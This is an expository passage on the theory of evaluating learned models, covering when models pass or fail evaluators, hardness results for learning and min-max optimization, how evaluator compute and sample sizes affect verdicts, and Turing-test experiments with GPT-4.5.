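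- **From passing to learning.** With O(1/ε⁵) calls to a procedure that finds passing models at a level on the order of ε², one can build a predictor whose average error |y − p(x)| is within ε of the best in the class. This is the new result.

For ε = 0.1, these are 100 and 100,000 calls, each times a constant. Up to polynomial factors, the two tasks are equally hard.

The three-bit example shows how repeated calls extract information from an unhelpful procedure. Suppose the procedure first returns a model that copies the first bit. The learner splits the questions into two groups by that bit and asks for a model that passes within each group. Copying the first bit now fails, because it gives the same answer to every question in a group. Copying the second bit still passes, so suppose the procedure returns that model next. The learner averages the two models, giving the second twice the weight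 of the first. The average takes a different value for each combination of the first two bits, and the learner asks for a model that passes within each of the four resulting groups. Within a group, the number of ones determines the third bit, so the evaluators can check every answer, and only a model that gives the third bit passes.

In general, the learner keeps splitting the questions by the average of the models it has received, and its final predictor combines these averages. Every passing model has whatever features of the target the class can detect, so averaging preserves them, while the arbitrary parts tend to cancel out. The proof treats each question as a forecasting game in which the learner uses the average of past models to predict the next model's answer. Over the whole run, the learner's loss is nearly as low as that of any rule in the class. Because each model passes, the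 tests can't distinguish the models' answers from the target's, so the same comparison holds when the loss is measured on the target's answers.

The exponent of 5 comes from multiplying three factors. The learner goes through about 1/ε² rounds, and in each round it sorts the questions into about 1/ε groups. Getting a model that passes within a single group takes about 1/ε² calls, because the procedure accepts only data in which the questions follow their usual distribution. The learner must therefore send questions from every group, using the target's answers inside the group of interest and the previously returned model's answers elsewhere. Outside the group, each model imitates the one before it, so most of the errors there cancel when summed over all the calls, and the average of the returned models passes inside the group.

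Some targets require many rounds. With 101 bits instead of three, the majority is right about 54% of the time, and the procedure can return up to 100 different useless bits before it must return the right one. Casacuberta and colleagues use this example to prove that any learner that only combines the returned answers question by question needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. They leave open how many calls to the original procedure are necessary.

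The theorem applies only when answers are yes or no and the distribution of questions is fixed and known in advance. Most importantly, the procedure for finding passing models must work for any labels, because the learner gives it invented ones. A procedure that works only for some natural family of targets might exist even if agnostic learning is infeasible.

In this setting, every hardness result for agnostic learning implies a hardness result for finding a passing model. Halfspaces are one example. A halfspace is a test that adds up the numbers in a question with fixed weights and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* showed in 2023 that halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically under a cryptographic assumption, even when the questions follow a known Gaussian distribution. Under the same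 assumption, when the evaluators are halfspaces and ε has to be small, any efficient procedure therefore fails to find a passing model for some targets, even though the regularity lemma guarantees that each of those targets has one made of O(1/ε²) tests.

### Learning from acceptance rates

When a learner sees only how often an evaluator accepts, finding a passing model can be hard, and showing this requires no cryptographic assumption. For example, suppose a public leaderboard runs any submitted model on the target's questions and reports its accuracy, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. Each question is a string of 100 random bits. The target's answer, which has no noise, is the parity of the bits in a hidden set of positions, which could be any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets.

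Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the questions, so they are uncorrelated. This limits how many of them a single model can resemble, just as an arrow of length 1 can't point strongly along many perpendicular directions at once. The squares of a model's correlations with the 2¹⁰⁰ parities add up to at most 1. The leaderboard shows something other than 50.0% only if the model's correlation with the hidden parity is at least 0.001 in size. The square of 0.001 is one in a million, so a model can have a correlation that large with at most a million of the parities.

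Each submission therefore tests at most a million of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. If the hidden set is random, a learner that makes 10¹⁸ submissions has less than a one in a million chance of ever seeing a score other than 50.0%. A short program containing the hidden set would score 100%. The learner could find that set by Gaussian elimination from just over a hundred individual examples, so the task is hard because the learner sees only scores.

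The leaderboard is a case of learning by statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data, with an error of at most τ. An evaluator's acceptance rate on question-answer pairs is such an average, and so is the average of c(x)·(y − p(x)) in the boosting loop, after scaling. For a parity target, any φ can be split into a part that doesn't depend on the answer y and a part that is multiplied by y. Only the second part's average depends on the hidden set, so each query can test at most 1/τ² candidates. Strings of n bits give 2ⁿ candidates, so the learner needs on the order of τ²·2ⁿ queries.

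The equivalence between passing and learning also holds for statistical queries. Casacuberta and colleagues show how to rewrite any query about the invented labels as a query about the target's data with the same tolerance. So a lower bound on the number of queries needed for agnostic learning also applies to every query-based method of finding a passing model, not only the boosting loop.

For a broad family of classes over random bits, this number depends on the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the tests. If polynomials of degree 3 suffice, a learner can fit one directly. With 100 bits, such a polynomial has 166,751 coefficients, a manageable number. A parity of 20 bits is a product of 20 variables, and a polynomial of degree 20 over the same 100 bits has more than 5 × 10²⁰ coefficients, which is too many to fit directly.

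### Tests that need no search

If the tests have enough structure, the learner can pass all of them without searching for the one that detects the largest difference. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) does this for answers that can be words, numbers or lists of numbers. In each round, the learner sees a question, announces a probability distribution over the answers, and then sees the true answer, which an adversary may choose. Each test compares its average value on the true answers with its expected average value on answers drawn from the announced distributions.

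The restriction is that every test must be a weighted sum of known features. There can be infinitely many features, in which case the tests form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For predicting the next word of a text, the features could be the numbers that a fixed language model computes from the preceding words. After T rounds, the gap for such a test is at most 4·‖h‖·√(G/T), where ‖h‖ measures the size of the test's weights and G is the largest squared length of the feature vector. If ‖h‖ and G both equal 1, the gap is at most 0.05 after 6,400 rounds for all the infinitely many tests of this size at once.

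The learner keeps a running total of its past errors, weighted by the features. It chooses each new forecast so that, whatever the true answer is, the new error doesn't on average point in the direction of that total. Someone who takes T steps of length 1, each at a right angle to the line back to the start, ends up √T away from it. Similarly, the running total grows at most like √T, so the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Every test is a weighted sum of the same features, so when the average error on the features is small, no test has a large gap.

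In general, computing a single forecast with this property can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which computer scientists believe is infeasible. The learner instead picks its forecast at random from a carefully chosen distribution. Farina and Perdomo build on recent methods that compute such a distribution in polynomial time. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on an agnostic learner or successful training.

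The features limit how strong the guarantee is. One of the paper's examples is forecasting each day's rainfall in all 50 American states. The tests can check the average in each state and the correlation between any two states, given the day's weather data. The forecasts pass, but each is a distribution over just 51 possible rainfall patterns. An evaluator could easily detect this by counting the different patterns. More features make the tests stronger and the bound weaker. To cover every parity of 100 bits, the learner would need 2¹⁰⁰ features that each equal +1 or −1, so G would be 2¹⁰⁰ and a gap of 0.05 would take on the order of 10³⁴ rounds.

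### Minimizing next-token loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, without an evaluator. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that this training can still produce a model that passes a whole class of evaluators. Each evaluator receives the beginning of a real document followed by k more tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. Both the model and the evaluators are recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and keep a limited memory of earlier tokens.

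The training loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If an evaluator can tell the model from the real text with a distinction of α, one can improve the model by lowering the probability of continuations the evaluator flags as likely to be the model's and raising that of the others. This is the same boosting step, with multiplication in place of addition. Cao and Vempala show that this step lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) and that a slightly larger network can carry it out.

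The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be known. One can train networks of increasing size, each to the lowest loss possible for its size. If the next size up lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k), no evaluator in the class can have a distinction above ε for the current network, because otherwise the boosting step would have lowered the loss by more. The loss starts at log V for a vocabulary of V tokens and can't fall below zero, so it can drop by ε²/(4k) at most 4k·log V/ε² times. Choosing a size at random from ten times that many sizes gives at least a 90% chance of success and requires training only two sizes.

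The passing network has O(k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴) nodes, where ℓ is the number of nodes in the evaluators. For k = 10, ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about a billion times a constant. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the documents, so small errors don't build up over a long text in a way that an evaluator with a ten-token window could detect.

The bound on running time is far worse. To reweight continuations of k tokens, the network has to process every one, and each boosting step repeats this on top of the previous steps. For the values above, with a small vocabulary and the hidden constants set to 1, the number of computation steps has more than 4,000 digits. Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some texts. If each document consists of a random number followed by its prime factors, a small evaluator can multiply the factors and check that they are prime, but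 a model that passes has to factor the number.

The theorem also assumes that training succeeds. Its central lemma concerns a network with the lowest possible loss among all networks within given limits on size, memory and running time. If training instead ends within η of the lowest loss, the same argument works, but the bound on the distinction rises from ε to √(ε² + 4kη). For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.00025 per token raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.14.

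No known method is guaranteed to get that close to the minimum loss. In practice developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and the theorem doesn't show that this reaches the minimum. It almost certainly can't for some texts. For example, if each document lists random bits followed by their noisy parity over a hidden set of positions, a small network that contains those positions has the lowest loss, and finding it means solving the noisy-parity problem. Minimizing the loss therefore avoids the search for a test but can be just as hard.

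### Adversarial training

Generative adversarial networks resemble the boosting loop more closely, because the discriminator is trained to detect differences and the generator is trained to remove them. But the discriminator is trained by gradient descent, so it may miss a difference. The generator also doesn't add the discriminator's test to a growing sum. Instead, each update changes the generator's parameters slightly and can undo earlier corrections, so the training has no counterpart to the squared error, which falls in every round of the boosting loop.

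Gradient steps can move players away from an equilibrium even in a very simple game, such as one where the first player chooses x to make the product xy small and the second chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. The point (x, y) circles the equilibrium and moves about 0.5% further away with each step, so after 100 steps it is 64% further away than at the start. Other methods solve this game easily. For the more complicated functions that arise with neural networks, researchers have found strong evidence that no efficient method always works.

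Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study a function f(x, y) of two lists of numbers. One player chooses x to lower f, and the other chooses y to raise it. An equilibrium need not exist. For example, if f is (x − y)² and x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1, the first player always wants to match the second, who always wants to move away. Even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general. A weaker goal is a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by a small move. If f is smooth and the moves are small enough, a local equilibrium always exists, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete.

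PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end. In the standard example, an efficient program gives the next and previous stops from any point on a network of paths, and the task is to find an endpoint other than the known start. Following the path from the known start always leads to one, but the path may have exponentially many stops. This problem is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, and they could be if P equalled NP.

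Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without this assumption, that any method that can only request the values and gradients of f may need a number of requests that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a single player who only wants to lower f, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with O(L/ε) requests, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. This bound doesn't depend on the number of variables.

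The hardness proof of 2020 used constraints that tie the two players' choices together, which a generator and a discriminator don't normally have. Later papers strengthened the result, and two from 2026 removed this limitation:

- *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) keeps constraints of this kind, but shows that when they differ between the two players, the problem is PPAD-hard even if f is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.
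- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove PPAD-hardness when every variable can range freely between 0 and 1. They link the result to the frustrations of training adversarial networks, and explain that gradient steps by two opponents have no quantity that keeps improving, which fits the observed tendency to go in circles.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that the problem stays PPAD-hard when f is a quadratic polynomial in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

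These are worst-case results about finding equilibria, which are not the same as passing models. At a local equilibrium, the discriminator may be a poor test that no small change improves, while another network of the same size could tell the generator's output from real data. A learner can also find a passing model without reaching an equilibrium, as Farina and Perdomo's method does for tests built from known features. The hardness results matter most for guarantees that assume an equilibrium, such as the debate theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, no efficient training method can reach even a local equilibrium in every game between two such opponents, so anyone who relies on such a guarantee needs separate evidence that training succeeds in their particular game.

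## What happens when one learner has more compute than the other

In the definition of pseudointelligence, the model learner and the evaluator learner work separately, each with its own compute budget. Murty and colleagues do not work out how the two budgets affect the verdict.

Suppose we fix the target, ε and the number of samples on each side, and vary only the number of steps each learner may take. A learner can leave extra steps unused, so if some model learner passes within a given budget, some model learner also passes within any larger one. Likewise, if no evaluator learner with a given budget can tell a model from the target, none with a smaller budget can. How much compute it takes to change the verdict depends on what each learner has to search for.

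### Evaluators that hold labelled answers

For the noisy-parity target with questions of 1,000 random bits and 10% errors, researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that finding the hidden positions is infeasible. If that is true, a model learner can't find them and can do no better than output a model that answers by flipping a coin.

The evaluator learner only stores 200 labelled examples. The target's answer to a stored question matches the stored label 82% of the time, because both are noisy. The coin-flipping model's answer matches 50% of the time. If the evaluator asks all 200 questions and accepts when more than 66% of the answers match, Hoeffding's inequality implies that it rejects the target or accepts the coin-flipping model each with probability below 1 in 25,000.

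So the model fails, even though a small model that would pass exists. A model learner with enough compute to find the positions would output that small model. Its answers have exactly the same distribution as the target's, so it would pass every evaluator, no matter how much compute went into making one.

The evaluator learner wins here with almost no compute, even against a model learner that uses a billion times as much. It can do this because the labels, produced by someone who knew the hidden positions, contain the results of a computation that it never has to perform. It loses this advantage on questions whose answers nobody can supply, such as those that debate is meant for.

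### Evaluators that have to search

Suppose the target produces each 80-bit string by drawing a fresh 40-bit seed at random and running a pseudorandom generator, a public program that stretches the seed into a longer string that looks random. The model learner receives some of these strings, finds no pattern, and outputs a model that picks each of the 80 bits uniformly at random. The evaluator receives one string.

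The target can produce at most 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁸⁰ possible strings. An evaluator that accepts exactly those strings always accepts the target, and accepts the model with probability at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. To build this evaluator, its learner can run the generator on every seed and store the results. At a billion seeds a second, this takes about 18 minutes, and the list fills about 11 terabytes. The learner could also skip the list and output a short program that repeats the search for each string, so the 18-minute search would run during questioning instead of training.

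A partial search produces a weaker evaluator. If the evaluator learner lists the outputs of 1% of the seeds, the evaluator accepts the target about 1% of the time and the model almost never, so the distinction is about 0.01. The distinction grows in proportion to the number of seeds tried. At ε = 0.05, the model passes until the evaluator learner has tried about 55 billion seeds, which takes 55 seconds.

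These figures depend on the assumption that no method of recognising the generator's outputs is faster than trying the seeds one by one. Nobody has proved this for any generator in practical use. If it is true for a generator with 80-bit seeds and 160-bit outputs, searching all the seeds at the same speed takes about 38 million years, and searching 5% of them, which is enough to make the model fail, takes 1.9 million years.

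The evaluator must also be limited to a few strings, because with enough of them it can tell the target from the coin-flipping model by looking for repeats instead of searching the seeds. The target has only 2⁴⁰ outputs, so 3 million of its strings contain a repeat about 98% of the time, while 3 million strings from the coin-flipping model almost never do. With 80-bit seeds, the evaluator needs about 1.3 trillion strings for an even chance of a repeat, which is a large number but still far less work than trying 2⁸⁰ seeds.

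Cryptographers use two notions of closeness to separate the differences that exist between distributions from those an evaluator can feasibly detect. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest distinction that any evaluator can achieve from one sample. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) stresses that this definition places no limit on the evaluator's computation. Computational indistinguishability requires only that no efficient evaluator can tell the distributions apart. Negligible statistical distance implies computational indistinguishability, but the converse fails in general, as *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* notes. In the seed example, the statistical distance is almost 1, yet an efficient evaluator cannot tell the distributions apart.

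*Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* includes a theorem that efficient procedures can generate two distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable if and only if one-way functions exist. If they do, an evaluator that tells a model from the target can exist but be computationally out of reach, just as a passing model often is. The boosting loop depends on a similar search for an evaluator, which Casacuberta and colleagues proved to be about as hard as agnostic learning.

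The table sets out the verdicts at ε = 0.05:

| Target | What the model learner can afford | What the evaluator learner can afford | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy parity, with labelled examples | Not enough to find the hidden positions, so the model flips a coin | Storing 200 examples | Fail: 50% agreement against 82% |
| Noisy parity, with labelled examples | Enough to find the hidden positions | Any amount | Pass: the distinction is zero |
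| 80-bit strings from 40-bit seeds | A model that flips 80 coins | Fewer than 55 billion seeds | Pass |
| 80-bit strings from 40-bit seeds | A model that flips 80 coins | All 2⁴⁰ seeds, in 18 minutes | Fail: the distinction is almost 1 |
| 160-bit strings from 80-bit seeds | A model that flips 160 coins | Anything less than 1.9 million years of search | Pass |

The ratio of the two budgets doesn't determine which learner wins. In the top row, the evaluator learner wins with a tiny fraction of the model learner's compute, while in the bottom row it loses despite having vastly more. Murty and colleagues' advice to match spending on models with spending on evaluation helps when the evaluator's search is feasible, as with 40-bit seeds. It does little when reliable labels already determine the outcome, or when the search is too long for any realistic budget.

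### A distance that no efficient network can detect

The seed example uses strings of bits, but the same thing can happen with neural networks that generate images or other lists of numbers. The Wasserstein distance is a common way to compare the distribution of such a network's outputs with the target distribution. If you picture each distribution as a heap of sand, it is the least average distance you must move the sand to turn one heap into the other. Equivalently, it is the largest possible difference between the average values of a 1-Lipschitz function on the two distributions. A 1-Lipschitz function is one whose value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs.

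An adversarial network can't test all such functions because its discriminator is a network of limited size. A generator may therefore pass every such discriminator and still be far from the target. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn’t Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, show that even a discriminator much larger than the generator probably won't always detect the difference.

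Their result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. The output must be longer than the seed by a polynomial factor and look random to every circuit of polynomial size. The assumption is standard in cryptography, but it is stronger than assuming that pseudorandom generators exist.

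Under this assumption, for a wide range of target distributions, there is a small ReLU network with a constant number of layers whose output distribution is far from the target in Wasserstein distance. No ReLU network with polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant can distinguish that output from the target with more than a negligible advantage. The target must be diverse, meaning that no distribution concentrated on too few points comes close to it. Chen and colleagues argue that any reasonable distribution of real images meets this condition because it isn't concentrated on a few images.

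The proof is simplest when the target is a string of d fair coin flips, written as +1s and −1s. The model feeds m random bits into a local generator, where each output bit depends on so few inputs that a network of constant size can compute it. The model can produce at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᵈ strings, and any two different strings are at least 2 apart. At least a fraction 1 − 2^(m−d) of the probability therefore has to move a distance of 2 or more, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 2(1 − 2^(m−d)), which is close to 2 when d is much larger than m.

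To see why no discriminator can distinguish the model from the target, suppose that some network's average output differed noticeably between them. Then its output would exceed some threshold noticeably more often on one than on the other. A circuit of polynomial size can run the network and make this comparison, so it would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, contrary to the assumption. For targets made of continuous numbers, Chen and colleagues combine groups of the generator's output bits into numbers between 0 and 1 and pass these through the network that defines the target.

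A model of an arbitrary target may have to be nearly as large as the evaluators it passes. Here the target is simple, and the model can be much weaker than the discriminators. Chen and colleagues chose local generators to keep the model weak. A general pseudorandom generator would also fool the discriminators, but the output of a network that computes one may change exponentially fast with its input, which would put the network in a stronger class than the discriminators.

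They also tried the construction in practice. Their generator stretched a 50-bit seed into 200 bits. Each output bit was the product of three randomly chosen seed bits, written as +1 or −1, and the logical "and" of two others. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to tell these strings from random ones. The test loss of all four stayed above zero, which on their scale is the loss from giving every string a 50% chance of being real.

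Ordinary training didn't find a distinguishing network in the experiment, but this doesn't show that finding one is infeasible at this size. Trying all 2⁵⁰ seeds at a billion a second would take 13 days and expose the generator. The theorem concerns seeds that keep getting longer, for which this search soon becomes infeasible.

Proving that a generator passes can be as hard as detecting that it should fail. Chen and colleagues consider generators that turn m random numbers into somewhat more than m·log m numbers. If someone explicitly constructed one and proved, without unproven assumptions, that its output fools every discriminator with a constant number of layers and only slightly more units than there are outputs, the proof would also separate two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹. Researchers have been unable to separate them for decades.

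The result has two main limitations, both of which the authors discuss. First, they designed the generator themselves, and adversarial training is very unlikely to produce it, so training may avoid such cases. Second, the Wasserstein distance may be too strict a standard. A generator whose output passes every polynomial-time evaluator should be good enough for people and for any later program that uses that output, since the program presumably runs in polynomial time too.

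### When both learners have the same budget

In self-evaluation, the same procedure produces both the model and the evaluator, so the two sides have equal compute. Murty and colleagues describe a simple version for yes-or-no questions. The learner produces a model g, and the evaluator built from g draws a question, asks it, and accepts if the answer matches g's.

Equal compute does not make this test fair, because the model passes whether or not the learner finds the hidden positions. Suppose the learner is run twice on the noisy parity, with separate samples. If it has too little compute to find the positions, both runs produce a model that guesses at random. The evaluator then accepts both the target and the model half the time, so the distinction is zero and the model passes. If the learner has enough compute, the evaluator accepts both 82% of the time, and the model passes again. The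 200 stored examples would have distinguished these two cases, and they took far less compute to prepare.

Self-evaluation can detect some failures. Suppose both runs pick up the same shortcut, a fixed rule that agrees with the target on 70% of questions. The evaluator accepts the model every time and the target 70% of the time, so the distinction is 0.3 and the model fails. But someone has to run the evaluator on the target to discover this. A person who sees only that the evaluator always accepts the model may conclude that the model passed.

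The definition also requires the two runs to use independent samples. Murty and colleagues note that researchers have usually derived the evaluator directly from the trained model, so the evaluator shares any accidental errors from that training run. If the model learned a wrong answer from its data, its answer is compared with the same mistake, whereas a second run on separate data would probably not share it. Self-evaluation may still have other uses, such as assisting human evaluators.

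With labelled examples, an evaluator learner can make much better use of an equal compute budget. In adversarial evaluation, which Murty and colleagues also fit into their framework, the learner uses an auxiliary model to find difficult questions. Suppose each question has one right answer, and models of a certain kind learn a shortcut that is right on 95% of questions. A static dataset gives such a model a distinction of 0.05, so it passes at ε = 0.05. If the evaluator learner trains its own model of the same kind and tests it on 1,000 labelled examples, it can keep only the 50 or so that its model gets wrong. Another model with the same shortcut gets all of these wrong, while the target gets them all right, so the distinction rises to 1. This takes roughly one more training run. The gain is smaller if the model under test has learned a different shortcut.

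### What finite samples can establish

An evaluator with unlimited compute may still have too few samples to decide between two models. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) isolates this limit with an evaluator that must decide which of two candidate models is closer to a target distribution. The evaluator has unlimited compute and is given both models' exact distributions, but it has only a finite number of samples from the target.

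The first measure of closeness is the largest distinction that any test in a given class achieves on a single sample. The number of samples the evaluator needs depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that the tests can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the evaluator can estimate each model's distance from the target to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² samples.

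If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of samples guarantees a correct ranking. The evaluator can only guarantee that the model it picks is at most about three times as far from the target as the other one. Given models at distances of 0.1 and 0.25, it may pick the one at 0.25. To get this guarantee, it finds the test that best separates the two models, estimates that test's average on the target, and picks the model whose own average is closer to that estimate.

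The factor of three comes from adding up distances. Suppose the evaluator picks model A, and model B is at distance D from the target. On the chosen test, which is the one that separates the two models best, B's average is at most D from the target's, and A's is at least as close, so their averages differ by at most 2D. Since no test separates them more, A is at most 2D from B, and therefore at most 3D from the target. The evaluator has to estimate only one average, so about 4,200 samples are enough to keep the additional error below 0.05 with 99% probability, however rich the class of tests is.

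Aiyer and colleagues proved that no method improves on the factor of three for tests that accept or reject, but left the question open for tests that give a score. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) settled it a few months later. It showed that for every class of tests with bounded scores, either samples can determine the distance to any precision, or three is the best possible factor. When only N different data points are possible, on the order of N/ε² samples always suffice, but this is impractical for 200-bit strings, where N is 2²⁰⁰.

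In the seed example, by contrast, the evaluator has enough data but too little compute. If it could compute which strings the generator can produce, it would almost never make a mistake, even with only one string to judge from.

Some measures of closeness cannot be reliably estimated from samples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the target's data, of the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the model's. Aiyer and colleagues consider two distributions that almost always produce the same outcome. Each also has a rare outcome with probability η, to which the other gives a probability e^M times smaller. With η equal to one in a million and M equal to 10 million, the KL divergence between the distributions is about 10, so either is a very poor model of the other by this measure. But 1,000 samples have only about a 0.1% chance of containing either rare outcome,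 so the evaluator can do little better than guess which distribution is which. The same problem arises for any number of samples if η is small enough.

The usual training loss for language models equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. When a model is evaluated on this loss, one test document to which it assigns almost no probability can outweigh its behaviour on all the others.

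For tests that look at one sample, the VC dimension is the measure of expressivity that Murty and colleagues found missing for evaluators. The fat-shattering dimension is its counterpart for scores. These two dimensions determine whether a distance can be determined from samples, but not always how many samples are needed. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no countable list of formulas covers the sample requirements of all such classes of tests, so no single number can determine those requirements as the VC dimension does for ordinary classification.

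Testing a model's answers raises a separate problem, since a model can be right on average and still fail in rare cases. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies an evaluator that tries to count the questions on which a model fails. Suppose the questions are strings of n bits and the evaluator may ask T of them. If T·(2M + 1) is at most 2^(n−2), no evaluator can determine the number of failures to within M with a probability of at least 2/3, even if it has unlimited compute and chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

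For 100-bit questions and a trillion queries, M is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a single block of about 3 × 10¹⁷ consecutive questions, placed at random. A trillion queries hit the block with probability at most 1/4. The faulty model needs only a small circuit, because checking whether a question is in the block only requires comparing it with two fixed numbers. Limiting the size of the model therefore doesn't help the evaluator.

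Knowing more about the model can help the evaluator a great deal. If the evaluator knows that the model's errors form a parity, then the model gets either none or exactly half of all questions wrong. If there are errors, seven random questions will therefore reveal at least one more than 99% of the time.

Average performance is easier to establish, but only for the distribution the test questions come from. Wu and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to estimate a model's average performance in m environments, each with its own distribution of questions. In the worst case this takes on the order of m/ε² samples, no better than testing each environment separately. If the environments overlap, the evaluator can reuse samples. Suppose there are a million environments, each containing half of the questions in a common pool. The evaluator can draw questions from the whole pool and, for each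 environment, count the answers to its questions twice and ignore the rest. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 15,000 samples instead of 400 million, up to constant factors.

All these guarantees require samples that the model learner hasn't seen and so can't have memorized. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies when an evaluator can still measure a model's performance if the model learner may have seen the whole test set. When the evaluator sees only the model's answers on that set, it can do this if and only if a small number of questions accounts for nearly all of the distribution.

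The evaluator in Talwar's proof divides its samples into two parts. It records the model's answers to the questions in the first part and uses those answers to score the second. Any question in the second part that didn't appear in the first counts as an error. If the same questions keep coming up, few remain unseen, and a model that has memorized all the answers really performs well. Suppose only 1,000 different yes-or-no questions ever arise. Talwar's bound then requires about 790,000 samples to estimate the error rate to within 0.15 with 98% probability, whereas about 100 fresh samples would be enough.

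Some real distributions are concentrated enough for this. Talwar cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 10,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words made up nearly 93% of all word occurrences. But questions of 1,000 random bits essentially never repeat, so they require a fresh test set.

Talwar also considers an evaluator that can put new questions to the model without knowing their answers. Such questions help if the target has a known structure, for example if it is a noiseless parity on 100 bits. The sum of two questions is the string that has a 1 wherever exactly one of them does, and a parity's answer to the sum is always the sum of its answers to the two questions. The evaluator can check this rule on random questions to see whether the model is close to some parity. To learn what that parity gives for a stored question x, the evaluator draws a random string r, asks the model about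 r and x + r, and adds the answers. Each question looks random to the model, so memorizing x does not help it. If the results match the labels on 110 stored examples, the parity is the right one, except with a probability of about one in a thousand. The evaluator does not need to solve for the hidden positions or obtain a fresh label.

### What a pass and a fail establish

A single rejection does not mean the model has failed, because an evaluator that asks one stored noisy-parity question rejects even the target 18% of the time. Estimating the acceptance rates of the model and the target to within 0.01, with 99% confidence, takes about 30,000 independent runs on each.

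When the distinction is larger than ε, the model and the target behave differently on the questions that the evaluator asks. This conclusion needs no cryptographic assumption and holds however little compute went into the evaluator. The model isn't necessarily worse than the target, since a model can also fail for making too few errors. A passing model may still exist, and a learner with more compute might find it. The learner that produced the failed model may still be pseudointelligent, because with δ = 0.01 the definition allows one training run in a hundred to fail. Judging the learner requires repeating the training on fresh samples.

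A distinction of at most ε means only that this evaluator accepts the model and the target at nearly the same rate. If the evaluator learner produced this evaluator from separate samples, and repeated trials give the same result, the conclusion extends to the evaluators that the learner typically produces with that many samples and that much compute. It doesn't extend to evaluators from a learner with a larger budget, and it doesn't show that the model is close to the target in statistical or Wasserstein distance.

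A model that passes can also still fail on rare questions. If it answers 3,000 random questions without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 0.1%. But it could still fail every question of one particular kind, if that kind makes up less than 0.1% of the total.

Claiming that a model passes every efficient evaluator requires a proof, and outside special cases such proofs rest on unproven assumptions. Where the claim holds, the model is nearly as good as the target for any efficient use, even if the two are statistically far apart. If an efficient program gave noticeably different results with the model's answers than with the target's, it could be turned into an efficient evaluator that tells the two apart, which would contradict the claim.

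Giving the evaluator's learner more compute can turn a pass into a fail, but it can't reverse a fail. The coin-flipping model of 160-bit strings passes today if no method works better than trying the seeds. A learner that could try them 2 million times as fast, at 2 × 10¹⁵ a second, would get through 5% of them in about a year, and the model would then fail at ε = 0.05.

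## Experiments that vary the evaluator's resources

With pseudorandom strings, we can calculate how much compute the evaluator needs to turn a pass into a fail. Nobody can calculate this for language models, but researchers have run experiments with people, classifiers and other language models as evaluators. They have varied how much time the evaluators have, how many there are, what questions they may ask and what training they receive.

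These experiments measure how the evaluator's resources affect whether a model passes. They can't show that finding a passing model is infeasible, because that would mean every efficient learner fails, and no experiment can test them all.

### Human judges with more time

In the usual form of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which one is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of 1,023 five-minute games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character.

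GPT-4.5 fails by the framework's standard. If interrogators couldn't tell a model from a person, they would pick the model as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of games and the real person in 27%, a distinction of 0.46. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of games.

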